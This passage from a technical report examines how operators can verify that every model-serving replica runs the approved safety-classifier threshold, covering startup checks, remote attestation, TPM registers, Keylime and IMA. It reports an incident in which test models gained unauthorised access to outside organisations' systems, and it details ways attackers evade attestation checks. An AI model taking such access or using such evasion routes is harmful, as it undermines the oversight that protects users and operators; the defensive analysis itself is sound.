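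Gatekeeper, a tool for enforcing rules in Kubernetes, fails open by default. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* says that Gatekeeper does not enforce its rules while its webhook is unreachable, and that a later audit should find any violations that got through. This delay may be acceptable for a missing label, but a replica with the wrong safety threshold could answer harmful requests before the audit finds the error.

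A check that fails closed can also block the changes needed to repair it. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* recreates an outage, first described by the company Jetstack, in which the service behind a webhook became unavailable. Kubernetes then rejected every change that needed the webhook's approval, including the changes needed to restart the service. The guidance on good practices recommends exempting a webhook's own deployment from its rules. A model operator would need a similar exemption for the server that supplies the approved digests, and would have to protect that server in some other way.

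As a compromise, Kubernetes suggests that critical controls fail closed and less critical ones fail open. For instance, a model service might refuse to start if its blocking threshold is unverified, but start anyway if the unverified setting only controls the wording of its refusals.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs and discloses a failure that a startup check might have prevented. The models in the three incidents were deliberately run without the public service's classifiers and monitoring, so containment depended heavily on the sandbox, the isolated environment around the test. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, a partner company, had left the connection open.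 In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

The earliest incident dates from April, but neither company knew about the misconfiguration until July. Anthropic says careful validation of every internet access path beforehand would have helped reveal it sooner. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, which supports that criticism.

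Comparing digests might not have caught the open connection. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with its partner, so the partner could have approved the environment with the connection open, and every later run would have matched the approved digest. It would have been more useful to test the connection directly, by trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox and refusing to start the evaluation if the attempt succeeded.

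In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic admits it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default, and says this configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins". It also asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close human supervision. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

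The post does not specify how partners should verify the configuration, or whether a failed check automatically stops the evaluation. An evaluation can include thousands of runs, and a check made before it starts may not be repeated before each run.

Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which is closer to a startup check on safety settings. Its experience with training environments suggests that people can weaken such controls. After a month-long overhaul that began in April 2026, every repaired environment needed a new certification before another training run. But reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use too long.

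### Limits of a startup check

A replica that passes at 9 a.m. may have a different threshold by noon. Kubernetes runs a readiness probe for as long as the container exists, but this helps only if the probe checks the settings again each time. If the program stores the 9 a.m. result and returns it for every later probe, the replica will keep passing after its threshold has changed.

Kubernetes also relies on the replica to check itself. It accepts an exit code or status code from the container, so someone who can alter the container's software can replace the check with one line that always reports success. PCheck has a milder form of this weakness, because administrators can turn off the check for any parameter. This helps when a check raises false alarms, but an insider could use it to hide a change.

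Moving the comparison to another machine does not solve the problem if the replica still supplies its own digest. The approved digest is usually not secret, so an altered program could send it while running with a threshold of 0.99. The other machine needs evidence the replica's software cannot forge, such as measurements signed by the hardware.

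## How does remote attestation show what a server has loaded?

Remote attestation provides evidence that a replica's own software should not be able to forge. Most of the systems described below protect private data or check network equipment rather than check safety settings.

### Roles and message patterns

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, better known as RFC 9334, its number among the publications of the Internet Engineering Task Force. It defines three main roles:

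- The attester is the machine under examination, such as a replica. It produces evidence, which here means signed measurements.
- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects from an approved machine, and gives a verdict.
- The relying party acts on the verdict. In the fleet of 200, this could be the router, which would send requests only to replicas that had passed.

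The verifier relies on the chip's manufacturer to vouch for the key that signs the evidence, and on whoever approves the safety configuration to supply its reference value. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the reference values compromises the whole process. For example, if someone replaced the reference value for a threshold of 0.80 with the one for 0.99, the drifted replica would pass and the other 199 would fail.

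One operator may run the replicas, the verifier and the router. It can still use attestation to guard against its cloud host or its own mistakes, but an outsider who sees only the verdict has to trust the operator.

Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check pattern, the replica gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for a verdict. In the passport pattern, the replica sends its evidence to the verifier first and receives a signed verdict, which it can then show to any relying party.

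With passports, the router only has to check the verifier's signature, without contacting the verifier for every connection. If the verifier goes offline, existing verdicts remain usable until they expire. But a verdict can become outdated. If verdicts last five minutes, a replica that restarts with a threshold of 0.99 might be able to show its old verdict until it expires. A background check gives a newer verdict but fails whenever the verifier is unreachable.

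Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, uses both patterns in its Model Vault Encrypted service. Cohere's guide *Remote Attestation* describes a proxy, a program that runs on the customer's side and encrypts each request. On AMD processors, the proxy collects the evidence and checks most of it itself, so it is both the verifier and the relying party. On Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token. In either case, the proxy sends nothing if the check fails.

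### Measured boot and the extend operation

Measured boot is useful only if later programs cannot rewrite the recorded hashes. Many computers store these hashes in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with 8 to 24 registers, each just large enough for one hash.

As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, software cannot set one of these registers directly. It can only ask the chip to extend the register, which combines the existing value with the hash of a new item:

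new = H(old || H(item))

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the second string is appended to the first. The item might be the kernel (the core of the operating system) or a configuration file. After startup, the register holds a single hash that depends on every item and on their order.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this simplified example gives every item a three-digit fingerprint. To extend the register, the chip multiplies the old value by 7, adds the item's fingerprint and keeps the last three digits. The configuration's fingerprint covers the values after overrides, so it is 230 when the threshold is the approved 0.80 and 918 when it is 0.99.

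| Item | Fingerprint | Register on an approved replica | Register on the drifted replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 087 | 971 | 971 |
| Serving program | 655 | 452 | 452 |
| Configuration | 230 or 918 | 394 | 082 |

The expected value is 394, so the verifier rejects the drifted replica. The value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the approved replica measured its configuration before its serving program, the same four fingerprints would give 844. This dependence is useful because the serving program measures the configuration, and the verifier needs to check that the kernel measured the serving program first.

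Suppose somebody wants to hide the wrong threshold by changing the register from 082 back to 394. In the toy version, they can extend the register with a made-up fingerprint of 820, because 7 × 82 + 820 = 1,394, and the last three digits are 394. But with a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find the value they would need, and guessing it would take around 2^256 attempts.

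The other possibility is to reset the chip, which returns the register to its starting value. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) requires any such reset to also rerun the code that takes the first measurement. The replica then has to measure everything again, and a threshold of 0.99 again gives 082.

An attacker might instead alter the serving program so that it submits 230 while using 0.99. However, the kernel measures the serving program before running it. The altered program has a different fingerprint, so the register holds the wrong value before the configuration is loaded. An altered kernel is detected the same way, because the firmware measures it, and so on back to the first piece of code. Nothing measures that code, called the root of trust for measurement, so the verifier has to assume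 it is correct. A manufacturer can protect it by making it impossible to change.

A register shows that something differs but not which item. The machine therefore keeps an event log, which lists each item with its hash. The log has no signature of its own, but the verifier can check it by repeating the extensions from the log and comparing the result with the register's value.

The log also helps when a register has no single correct value. Operating systems do many things at once, so the order of later measurements can vary from one startup to the next. The verifier then confirms that the log matches the register before judging each entry separately. Fedorkow and colleagues describe a convention that puts most code in even-numbered registers and the associated configuration in odd-numbered ones, so that an operator can update one without changing the measurement of the other.

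### What the signed report contains

The verifier requests evidence by sending a nonce, and a TPM responds with a signed structure called a quote. According to Broken by Design's technical reference *TPM2 Quote*, the quote contains caller-supplied data (here, the nonce), clock and reset counters, the firmware version, a list of the selected registers and a digest of their values.

The TPM signs the quote with an attestation key whose private half never leaves the chip. The chip uses this key to sign only data it has produced itself. Otherwise, malicious software could write a false quote and have the chip sign it.

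The verifier also has to establish that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It does this with certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes the chain of certificates for AMD's server processors. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate AMD key, the intermediate key certifies the individual chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. A verifier that already has AMD's root certificate can check every link in this chain.

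Fedorkow and colleagues list the main reasons to distrust a device's evidence:

- The signature is invalid.
- The nonce doesn't match the one the verifier sent.
- The log doesn't reproduce the signed register values.
- An important log entry differs from its reference value.
- The evidence took too long to arrive.

The drifted replica has a genuine chip, so its signature is valid. Its nonce matches, it responds on time and its log reproduces the register. It fails only because the log contains the digest of a configuration with a threshold of 0.99. If somebody replaces that digest with the approved one, the log will no longer reproduce the register.

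Birkholz and colleagues also allow the verifier to accept any value in a range or a given set, instead of requiring an exact match. Ranges don't work for digests, because the digest of a configuration with a threshold of 0.79 has no useful numerical relation to the digest of one with a threshold of 0.80. But if the measured software includes the threshold in the evidence, the verifier could accept any threshold of 0.80 or less. The operator could then tighten the filter without issuing a new reference value.

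A valid certificate shows that the evidence comes from a genuine chip, but not that the chip is in the machine that will answer the request. To link the two, the replica creates a key for encrypted communication and includes it in the signed evidence. In Edgeless Systems' software, the AMD report contains a digest of the nonce and the machine's public key. If a customer encrypts a request with that key, only the attested machine should be able to read it, although attackers have found ways to pass off one machine's evidence as another's, as a later section explains.

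### TPMs, AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX

A TPM records what a machine loads but does not isolate the software afterwards, so an administrator with enough access can change the threshold in a running replica's memory without changing the TPM's registers. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX are processor features that add isolation by running a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, inside a TEE.

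| | TPM | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates memory from the host | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement before the machine starts | None by the chip itself | Launch digest | One build-time register |
| Measurements after it starts | Any number, by extending registers | None in the launch digest | Any number, by extending four registers |
| Key that signs the evidence | Attestation key in the TPM | Chip's own key, or one obtained from AMD | Key held in a separate Intel TEE |

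In SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the AMD chip measures the initial contents of the virtual machine before it runs, producing a launch digest. This digest takes up 48 bytes of the 1,184-byte report, according to Debian's *abi.go*, a source-code file for handling these reports. Another 64 bytes hold data supplied by the virtual machine, such as the digest of the nonce and public key in the previous example. The virtual machine can also choose whether the report is signed with a key derived from secrets unique to the chip or a key obtained from an AMD service, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation.

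The launch digest covers different components depending on how the service is built. On Secret Network's computing platform, it covers the firmware, the kernel and its startup options, the file system, and a file that lists the containers to run. If an operator wrote the blocking threshold into the container file, changing the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 would change the digest.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that when Cohere's service runs on AMD processors, the launch digest identifies only the firmware that provides a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM chip. The virtual TPM's registers cover the kernel, the file system and the configuration, and the AMD report authenticates the virtual TPM's keys. Checking only the launch digest would therefore not verify the configuration.

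TDX has one register for the measurement taken when the virtual machine is built and four that can be extended while it runs. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025) describes the run-time registers as similar to those of a TPM. In Cohere's service, the first run-time register covers the virtual firmware and its configuration, and the next two cover the kernel, its startup options and parts of the operating system. The fourth is for items loaded later, such as the software that runs the model and its configuration. A digest of the safety configuration would fit there. According to Linux kernel documentation (2025), Linux has also made TDX measurements available to software inside the virtual machine since version 6.16.

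Measurements provide little assurance if the virtual machine's isolation from its host has been turned off. Both AMD and Intel processors have a debug mode that lets the host inspect a confidential virtual machine, so Cohere tells customers to look for evidence that debugging is disabled. It also sets minimum security firmware versions for AMD processors. A verifier for safety settings would need the same checks, because a host with debug access might be able to change the threshold after the replica had measured it.

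### Adding the GPU

Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which the processor's launch digest and registers do not measure. NVIDIA therefore builds a private signing key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs at manufacture, which the GPU uses to support a separate attestation report. In Cohere's service, the GPU checks test whether the hardware is genuine, secure boot is on, debugging is off, and the firmware measurements match NVIDIA's reference values.

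These checks wouldn't detect the drifted replica. The threshold is part of the serving software, so raising it doesn't change the GPU's firmware measurements. GPU attestation still matters for safety because a classifier may run on the GPU, and tampered firmware could in principle change the scores that the serving software compares with the threshold.

A verifier also needs to know that the two reports come from the same server. Otherwise a host could combine a report from a correctly configured virtual machine with a report from a GPU in another server. Secret Network links them through the AMD report's 64-byte field, which contains a fingerprint of the machine's connection certificate and the nonce used in the GPU's report. The verifier checks the AMD signature, reads the nonce from that field and looks for the same nonce in the GPU report. A match shows that the virtual machine put that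 GPU report's nonce in the AMD report. The verifier still has to trust that the measured software requested the GPU report from the GPU it actually uses.

Birkholz and colleagues call a machine made of several attesters a composite device. One component collects evidence from the others and sends it all to the verifier. NVIDIA's attestation service checks such a bundle, which combines the GPU's report with measurements from the AMD or Intel processor.

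Running a GPU in confidential mode reduces throughput somewhat. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, tested a 397-billion-parameter model on its HGX B300 system and found that throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The attestation itself did not slow individual requests. NVIDIA measured a much smaller slowdown than Jin and colleagues did, but the two tests used different TEEs and workloads.

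### Two ways to measure a safety configuration

Operators can build the safety configuration into the measured image, or keep it separate and have measured code hash it as it loads.

Jin and colleagues took the first approach when they put the guardrail's configuration inside the measured program. Cohere's service shows how this can work for a file system too large to measure all at once. The system computes a tree of hashes over the whole file system and puts the top hash, called the root hash, in the kernel's startup options. A register in the virtual TPM then records a measurement of those options. If someone edits a threshold stored in that file system and rebuilds the image, the root hash changes, and so do the startup options and the register's value. If they edit the disk but keep the old root hash, the kernel detects the mismatch when it reads the altered data.

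In the second approach, a small loading program inside the measured image does the work:

1. The loader fetches the configuration and applies any overrides.
2. It hashes the resulting values to get the configuration digest.
3. It extends a register with that digest, or includes the digest in the signed report in some other way.
4. It passes exactly the same values to the classifiers and other safety measures.

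The verifier checks the measurement of the image to see which loader ran, and the configuration digest to see which settings that loader found. The loader in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* also compares the digests itself.

| | Built into the image | Hashed on loading |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the threshold | New image and a restart of every replica | New configuration file, sometimes without a restart |
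| New reference value needed | For the whole image | For the configuration only |
| What the verifier must trust | The hardware and the measured software | The same, with particular reliance on the loader |
| A likely mistake | A value outside the image overrides the measured one | The loader hashes different values from those in use |

A separate file makes urgent changes easier. For example, the operator can lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 by approving a new file, without changing the image.

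Reloading without a restart makes verification harder, though. For example, suppose a register records only the configuration, using the toy formula from earlier, and the configuration with 0.75 has the fingerprint 516. A replica that starts with the new file has a register value of 516. For a replica that started with 0.80 and then reloaded, the calculation is 7 × 230 + 516 = 2,126, which the formula reduces to 126. Both replicas now use the same settings, but their registers differ because the second still reflects the earlier configuration. The verifier has to read the event log to find out which configuration was loaded last.

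The second approach also depends heavily on a correct loader. As with a startup check, if the loader hashed the file before applying overrides, the drifted replica would produce the approved digest. The signature would be valid and the image would match, because the mistake is in the approved code. Someone therefore has to inspect the loader, and outsiders need a way to check that the measurement they receive corresponds to the code they inspect. According to Cohere's guide *Remote Attestation*, its code is open and anyone can rebuild the image and compare the measurements.

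The level of protection also depends on where the loader puts the digest. Once the loader has extended a register with the digest for 0.99, no program can remove that digest before the next reset. The 64-byte field in an AMD report gives weaker protection because software fills it in for each report, so an attacker who took control of the replica after startup could put the approved digest there. A virtual TPM avoids this problem on AMD machines, provided the attacker cannot also control it.

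An operator can combine the two approaches. The image could hold settings that should almost never change, such as whether the output classifier is on, and a separately measured file could hold thresholds that may need urgent changes. Neither approach covers a value that the replica later fetches from an unmeasured source.

Cohere measures configurations to keep customers' prompts private, and its two guides do not mention classifier thresholds. The same registers could hold the digest of a safety configuration, but Cohere's design is not evidence that any operator uses them that way.

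### How old is the evidence?

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to judge whether evidence is recent.

With synchronised clocks, the replica includes the time in its signed evidence, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. This takes only one message but requires the replica to have a trustworthy clock. For many TEEs, the only clock is outside the protected area, where the host may be able to change it.

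A nonce is a random number that the verifier sends to the replica. If the evidence contains that number, the replica must have signed the evidence after the verifier sent the number, so the replica does not need a clock. The verifier has to keep track of every nonce it has sent, and each check needs an extra exchange of messages.

The third method uses epoch identifiers. A central distributor sends the same identifier to all replicas and verifiers, then replaces it at regular intervals, such as once a minute. Each replica includes the latest identifier in its evidence. The verifier needs to remember only the last few identifiers, even if the fleet has thousands of replicas. But an attacker who can delay the distributor's messages might get a verifier to accept old evidence as current, and one who can alter them could keep the whole fleet in the same epoch indefinitely.

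All three methods can establish roughly when the replica signed the evidence, but not, by themselves, when it took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values may be much older than the signature, for example because the machine measured them at startup and stored them until a verifier requested them.

Suppose a replica measures its configuration at 9 a.m. on Monday. At noon on Wednesday the verifier sends a nonce, and two seconds later it has checked the reply. The signature is at most two seconds old, but the measurement of the threshold is 51 hours old. To limit the age of the measurement, the verifier can add two intervals:

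(time of verdict − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

The total here is 51 hours and two seconds. If the operator requires measurements less than an hour old, the evidence fails even though the nonce is correct. The calculation works only if the replica reliably reports how long ago it took the measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues' basic procedure does not directly link the two times.

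A change made directly in the replica's memory on Tuesday would leave no trace in Wednesday's evidence.

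## How can settings be checked while a server is running?

According to NVIDIA, a server normally goes through attestation once, before it receives secrets such as the key that decrypts the model. If the threshold changes from 0.80 to 0.99 an hour later, nobody receives new evidence.

After startup, an operator can prevent changes to a running replica, record the files that its programs open, or repeat the attestation at intervals. Engineers built most of the tools for general server security, and the tests described below did not measure safety settings. Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* describes a draft framework in which a server could keep giving evidence about AI safeguards, including guardrail configurations, among other things. Invary, the research organisation MITRE and the company Fr0ntierX contributed to the framework. Invary has a commercial interest in the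 idea because it sells software that checks running systems.

### Settings that cannot change while a replica runs

The operator can put the configuration on a read-only file system, have the serving program read it once at startup, and disable hot reloads, remote flags and any command that alters a setting. Changing the threshold then requires a restart, which triggers the startup check.

An ordinary read-only file system does little to stop an administrator, who may be able to make it writable again or place a different file over the original. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that resembles a safety filter, a machine that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. One process rewrites the messages and another decides which of them may leave, each following its own configuration file. One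 threat is an attacker who edits such a file so that forbidden messages get through, which is much like raising a safety filter's blocking threshold.

The defence relies on SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that can restrict which programs may write to which files, even when a program runs with administrator rights. It also locks SELinux's rules at startup, so nobody can relax them before the next restart without corrupting the kernel.

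Fixed settings slow down urgent changes. If an operator restarts the fleet's 200 replicas in batches of ten and each batch takes five minutes, lowering the threshold to 0.75 everywhere takes 100 minutes.

The threshold also has to be in memory while the classifier uses it, and a read-only disk does not protect memory. A TEE prevents the host from accessing that memory but doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the software inside. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux in a confidential virtual machine is just as vulnerable to malicious inputs as Linux anywhere else.

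### Measuring files as programs open them

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can continue measured boot after startup. A policy specifies which files and operations IMA monitors. When a program opens or runs one of those files, IMA hashes the contents, adds the file's path and hash to a measurement list, and extends a TPM register (usually number 10) with the new entry. Thomas and colleagues note that administrators can add rules to the policy while the machine is running, but a later rule cannot override an earlier one. An intruder therefore can't stop IMA from measuring a configuration file by adding an exception.

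The policy has to include that file. *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, a guide to the open-source attestation tool Keylime, gives a demonstration policy that measures programs, code libraries and kernel modules. The policy does not measure ordinary configuration files, so it would miss an edit from 0.80 to 0.99. It also skips file systems held in memory and the layered file systems that containers commonly use, and a replica's configuration could be in either. An operator has to write additional rules to cover safety settings. The operating-system project Kairos gives an example in which Keylime measures the configuration directories.

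IMA can also block access to a file whose hash is wrong, but this gives configuration files only limited protection. According to the IMA documentation, in enforce mode the kernel checks a file's stored hash when a program reads the file and updates the hash after a program finishes writing to it. If somebody on the running machine uses a text editor to change 0.80 to 0.99 in a configuration file, the kernel stores a new hash that matches the altered file. The stored hash is more useful against someone who alters the disk while the machine is off.

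A digital signature avoids this weakness because the kernel does not have the private key. Keylime can check the signatures that IMA adds to its list.

### One Keylime cycle

Keylime repeats attestation for as long as a machine runs. At intervals, a verifier elsewhere requests attestation evidence from an agent program on each machine. Before the first request, a separate service, the registrar, confirms that the agent's signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.

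Suppose the verifier checks a replica every ten minutes, and the IMA policy covers the configuration file. The check at 10:00 passes. At 10:04 somebody changes the threshold in the file to 0.99, and the serving program reloads it. The next check then runs as follows:

1. Challenge. At 10:10 the verifier sends the agent a nonce and asks for the value of register 10.
2. Quote. The TPM signs the register's value together with the nonce.
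3. Measurement list. The agent sends the quote and IMA's list. The verifier recalculates the register from the list and confirms that the result matches the signed value.
4. Policy comparison. The verifier looks up each file and hash in a list of approved ones. The configuration file now appears twice, with the approved hash from startup and an unknown hash from 10:04.
5. Revocation. The verifier marks the machine as failed and sends a revocation notice to the systems that rely on its verdict.

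Keylime's guide suggests testing this by running a harmless script that is not on the approved list. In its example, the verifier finds 781 acceptable entries and one unknown file, marks the machine as failed and stops checking it. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports a similar test, in which Keylime detected the violation in under a second.

The revocation notice does not stop the replica by itself. In the 2019 system, Keylime could revoke the keys for the server's network or disk encryption, which isolates the server. SUSE (2025), which includes Keylime in one of its operating systems, says that a failed check can also trigger custom scripts. For a model service, a script could make the router stop sending requests to that replica. The agent runs on the suspect machine, so the verifier should also treat a missing answer as a failure.

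The result is only as reliable as the TPM. Cloud customers often get a virtual TPM, and Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that no certification programme exists for these. Customers therefore usually have to trust the cloud provider that theirs works correctly. According to the guide, Keylime also has no specific support for TEEs yet.

### How many requests a wrong setting can affect

Let T be the time between checks, and L the time from a failed check until the router stops sending requests to the replica. If the setting changes at a random moment, the next check comes between zero and T later, or T/2 on average. The wrong setting therefore remains in use for

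T/2 + L on average, and T + L at worst.

With T = 10 minutes and L = 1 minute, that is 6 minutes on average and 11 minutes at worst. A replica that answers 50 requests a second would handle 18,000 requests in the average case and 33,000 in the worst.

| Time between checks | Reaction time | Requests on average | Requests at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 minute | 2,163,000 | 4,323,000 |
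| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 18,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| 1 second | 1 minute | 3,025 | 3,050 |
| 1 second | 1 second | 75 | 100 |

More frequent checks help less and less unless the response also becomes faster. If an engineer must spend half an hour confirming each alarm, shortening the interval between checks from ten minutes to one second only reduces the average number of affected requests from 105,000 to about 90,000.

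Checks every second are possible. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a system that watches AI agents on shared scientific computers and compares the files they open and the addresses they contact with what their task allows. With checks at one-second intervals, the median detection time was under a second for each of the four kinds of attack they tried. The computer's job scheduler then slows down, suspends or ends the agent's job, and the time it takes to do so counts towards L. The system checks an agent's behaviour rather than its settings, but the same calculation applies to checks of settings.

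Few of the 18,000 requests would be harmful in normal traffic. If a correct filter flags 0.05% of requests, as Cunningham and colleagues found in their trial, it would have blocked about nine of the 18,000. The faulty filter would still catch any of those nine that scored 0.99 or more. But somebody who changed the threshold on purpose could send harmful prompts immediately.

When a configuration push changes all 200 replicas at once, the timing of the checks greatly affects how many requests the fleet answers under the wrong threshold. If each replica receives 50 requests a second and is removed only after its own check fails, the average is 3.6 million. If the operator spreads the 200 checks evenly over the ten minutes, one runs every three seconds. Reversing the push at the first failure, again within a minute, would then reduce the average to about 615,000.

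These figures assume that a change happens at a random moment and stays in place until the next check. An attacker who knows the schedule can cause the worst case by making the change just after a check, or can reverse the change before the next check.

### Changes reversed between checks

A verifier can test the replica's current settings or examine a record of everything the replica has loaded since startup. If somebody changes a setting and then changes it back before the check, only the record shows the change.

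Suppose the loader extends a register every time it loads a configuration, which it could do with a TPM or the run-time registers in Intel TDX. At 10:02 somebody loads a file with a threshold of 0.99, and at 10:07 they restore the approved file. The last column uses the three-digit toy hashes from the earlier example.

| Time | Event | Threshold in force | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Check | 0.80 | 394 |
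| 10:02 | Loader reads the altered file | 0.99 | 676 |
| 10:07 | Loader reads the approved file | 0.80 | 962 |
| 10:10 | Check | 0.80 | 962 |

A check of the current state at 10:10 passes because the configuration digest is correct, even though the replica answered 15,000 requests with the weaker filter. The register shows that the configuration changed, because its value would otherwise still be 394. The register's log lists three loads and shows that the one at 10:02 was the wrong configuration.

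The record is complete only if every change goes through the loader, and a direct write to memory does not.

IMA's measurement list is less informative than the loader's record in this example. IMA would add the altered file's hash at 10:02, but probably not the approved file's hash at 10:07, because the list already has the same entry from startup. The last entry for the configuration would then be the altered file's hash, even though the replica is using the approved file again. Keylime's security guide says that the list cannot guarantee a file's current state.

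Any program on the machine can add entries to the log. An intruder who has loaded 0.99 could add a false entry for the approved file to make it look as if the setting had been corrected. But the intruder cannot remove the genuine entry for the altered file without breaking the log's match with the register. The verifier should therefore reject a replica if any entry since startup is unapproved, rather than rely on the most recent one. Limiting which programs can use the TPM also helps. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses SELinux to give a single trusted program exclusive access to the TPM functions that the design requires.

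Rebooting clears both the list and the register. Somebody could load 0.99, restore the approved file and reboot before the next check, and the new list would contain only approved entries. But the reset counter in the TPM's quotes would show the reboot, and the verifier should treat any unexplained reboot as a reason to investigate.

The verifier has to store the evidence it receives to keep the history through ordinary restarts. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a way to do this, so that an auditor can establish what state a machine was in at 3 p.m. yesterday. An operator could use the stored lists to tell a customer whether the threshold was 0.80 throughout the spring, except for any periods between a machine's last check before it stopped and its next start.

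### What IMA misses

IMA measures a file when a program opens or runs it. Once the serving program has copied the threshold into memory, IMA does not record changes to that copy because they involve no file. Thomas and colleagues use a separate tool, the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer, to examine the running kernel's memory for signs that an intruder has altered it. This protects IMA, which depends on the kernel, but the tool does not check the threshold in the serving program's memory.

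An operator can look for a threshold that has changed only in memory by repeating the startup check's test prompts while the replica runs. This test is less reliable if an intruder controls the replica and can recognise the prompts.

In February 2025 Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois described several other gaps to IMA's developers. His group had tested Keylime and IMA in a simulated deployment.

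In Wang's first example, an attacker runs a program in a directory that Keylime's policy ignores. IMA lists the program, but Keylime disregards the entry. The attacker can then move the program to another directory on the same file system and run it there. IMA treats it as a file it has already measured and adds no new entry until the machine reboots. Someone might hide an altered configuration file in the same way, by opening it in an ignored directory before moving it into place.

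He also found that an earlier version of a file can return unnoticed. If a machine has run an old program and then its replacement, both are already on the list, so IMA adds no new entry when an attacker restores the old one. This could hide a rollback of safety settings. For example, an operator might lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 in the morning without rebooting, and somebody might restore the old file in the afternoon. Both files were approved when IMA measured them, so the verifier would find nothing new to reject. A loader that extends a register at every load would record the return to 0.90.

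Wang's last example is particularly relevant to AI services, which often run on Python. If someone starts a script by passing it to an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs scripts, IMA may measure only the interpreter, so the list would be the same whichever script ran. Measuring every file that programs read would cover scripts, but Wang suspected that this would be unmanageable and far too slow.

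The kernel developers disputed some of this. One replied that IMA does not guarantee a file's location, because a program's integrity depends on the content it reads and not on the path. They agreed that IMA needs to detect rollbacks better, and said they would welcome a patch that made it measure files again. On scripts, they pointed to a change in Linux 6.14 that allows an interpreter to check a script with the kernel before running it, which also lets IMA measure the script. Each interpreter has to be modified to use this check, so the change only helps if the server's interpreter has been.

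Researchers have proposed extensions for other gaps. *PDRIMA* (2025) mentions one by Eckel and colleagues that measures text files IMA does not cover, possibly including configuration files. But *PDRIMA* points out that such extensions still rely on an uncorrupted kernel.

### False alarms and silent failures

Repeated checks can also reject replicas that have nothing wrong with them. Sasaki and colleagues summarise experiments by Ruffin and colleagues, who found that unexpected operating-system updates made Keylime's checks fail. An update replaces programs and libraries with versions whose hashes are not on the approved list. If the router removes every replica that fails, a routine update could take down much of a service even though all its safety settings are correct.

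Ruffin and colleagues also identified five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection by IMA. According to Sasaki and colleagues, generating policies automatically as the software changes reduces both problems. These policies also need protection, because anyone who can add hashes to them can approve a threshold of 0.99.

An operator could check safety settings under a separate policy from the rest of the system. A replica whose configuration file had an unknown hash would be removed from service at once, while an unknown system library would only trigger an alert to an engineer. This reduces unnecessary outages, but it gives more time to an attacker who replaces a library, which could then alter a safety threshold in memory.

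The checking software can fail without raising an alarm. GitLab's *Keylime* (2022) describes a fault in which the verifier's checking processes could stop while Keylime continued to report that a machine had passed. In the exposure calculation, T would be the time it took someone to notice. To limit the damage, the router could require a successful check within, say, the past 15 minutes and treat an older result as a failure.

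Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes a more recent fault in Keylime's push mode, where the verifier used a fixed number as the nonce instead of a random one. An attacker with full control of a replica could therefore collect valid quotes, then raise the threshold to 0.99 and pass every later check with the old quotes.

### What repeated checks cost

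Measured slowdowns are small. Thomas and colleagues report that attestation slowed their email system by about 1.3%. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* tested IMA while compiling the Linux kernel, a task that opens many files and runs many programs. IMA caused no noticeable slowdown, even though it measured every program that ran and every file the administrator account read. Neither test used a server running a language model, and GPU work might be affected differently.

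The verifier's work grows with the size of the fleet and the frequency of the checks. If it checks each of 200 replicas every ten minutes, it handles 28,800 checks a day. Checking every second raises that to more than 17 million.

Broader policies also produce longer measurement lists for the verifier to process. Linux's default policy can monitor too many files, so SUSE recommends a custom one. A policy limited to the safety configuration, the loader and the serving software would keep the list short and reduce false alarms from system updates, but it would leave more of the machine unmeasured.

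## How can one safety configuration be bound to every replica?

Startup checks and attestation examine one replica at a time, but a customer's next request may go to a replica that nobody has examined. To make a claim about the whole service, the operator needs to prevent any replica with the wrong configuration digest from answering requests.

### Why checking a few replicas is not enough

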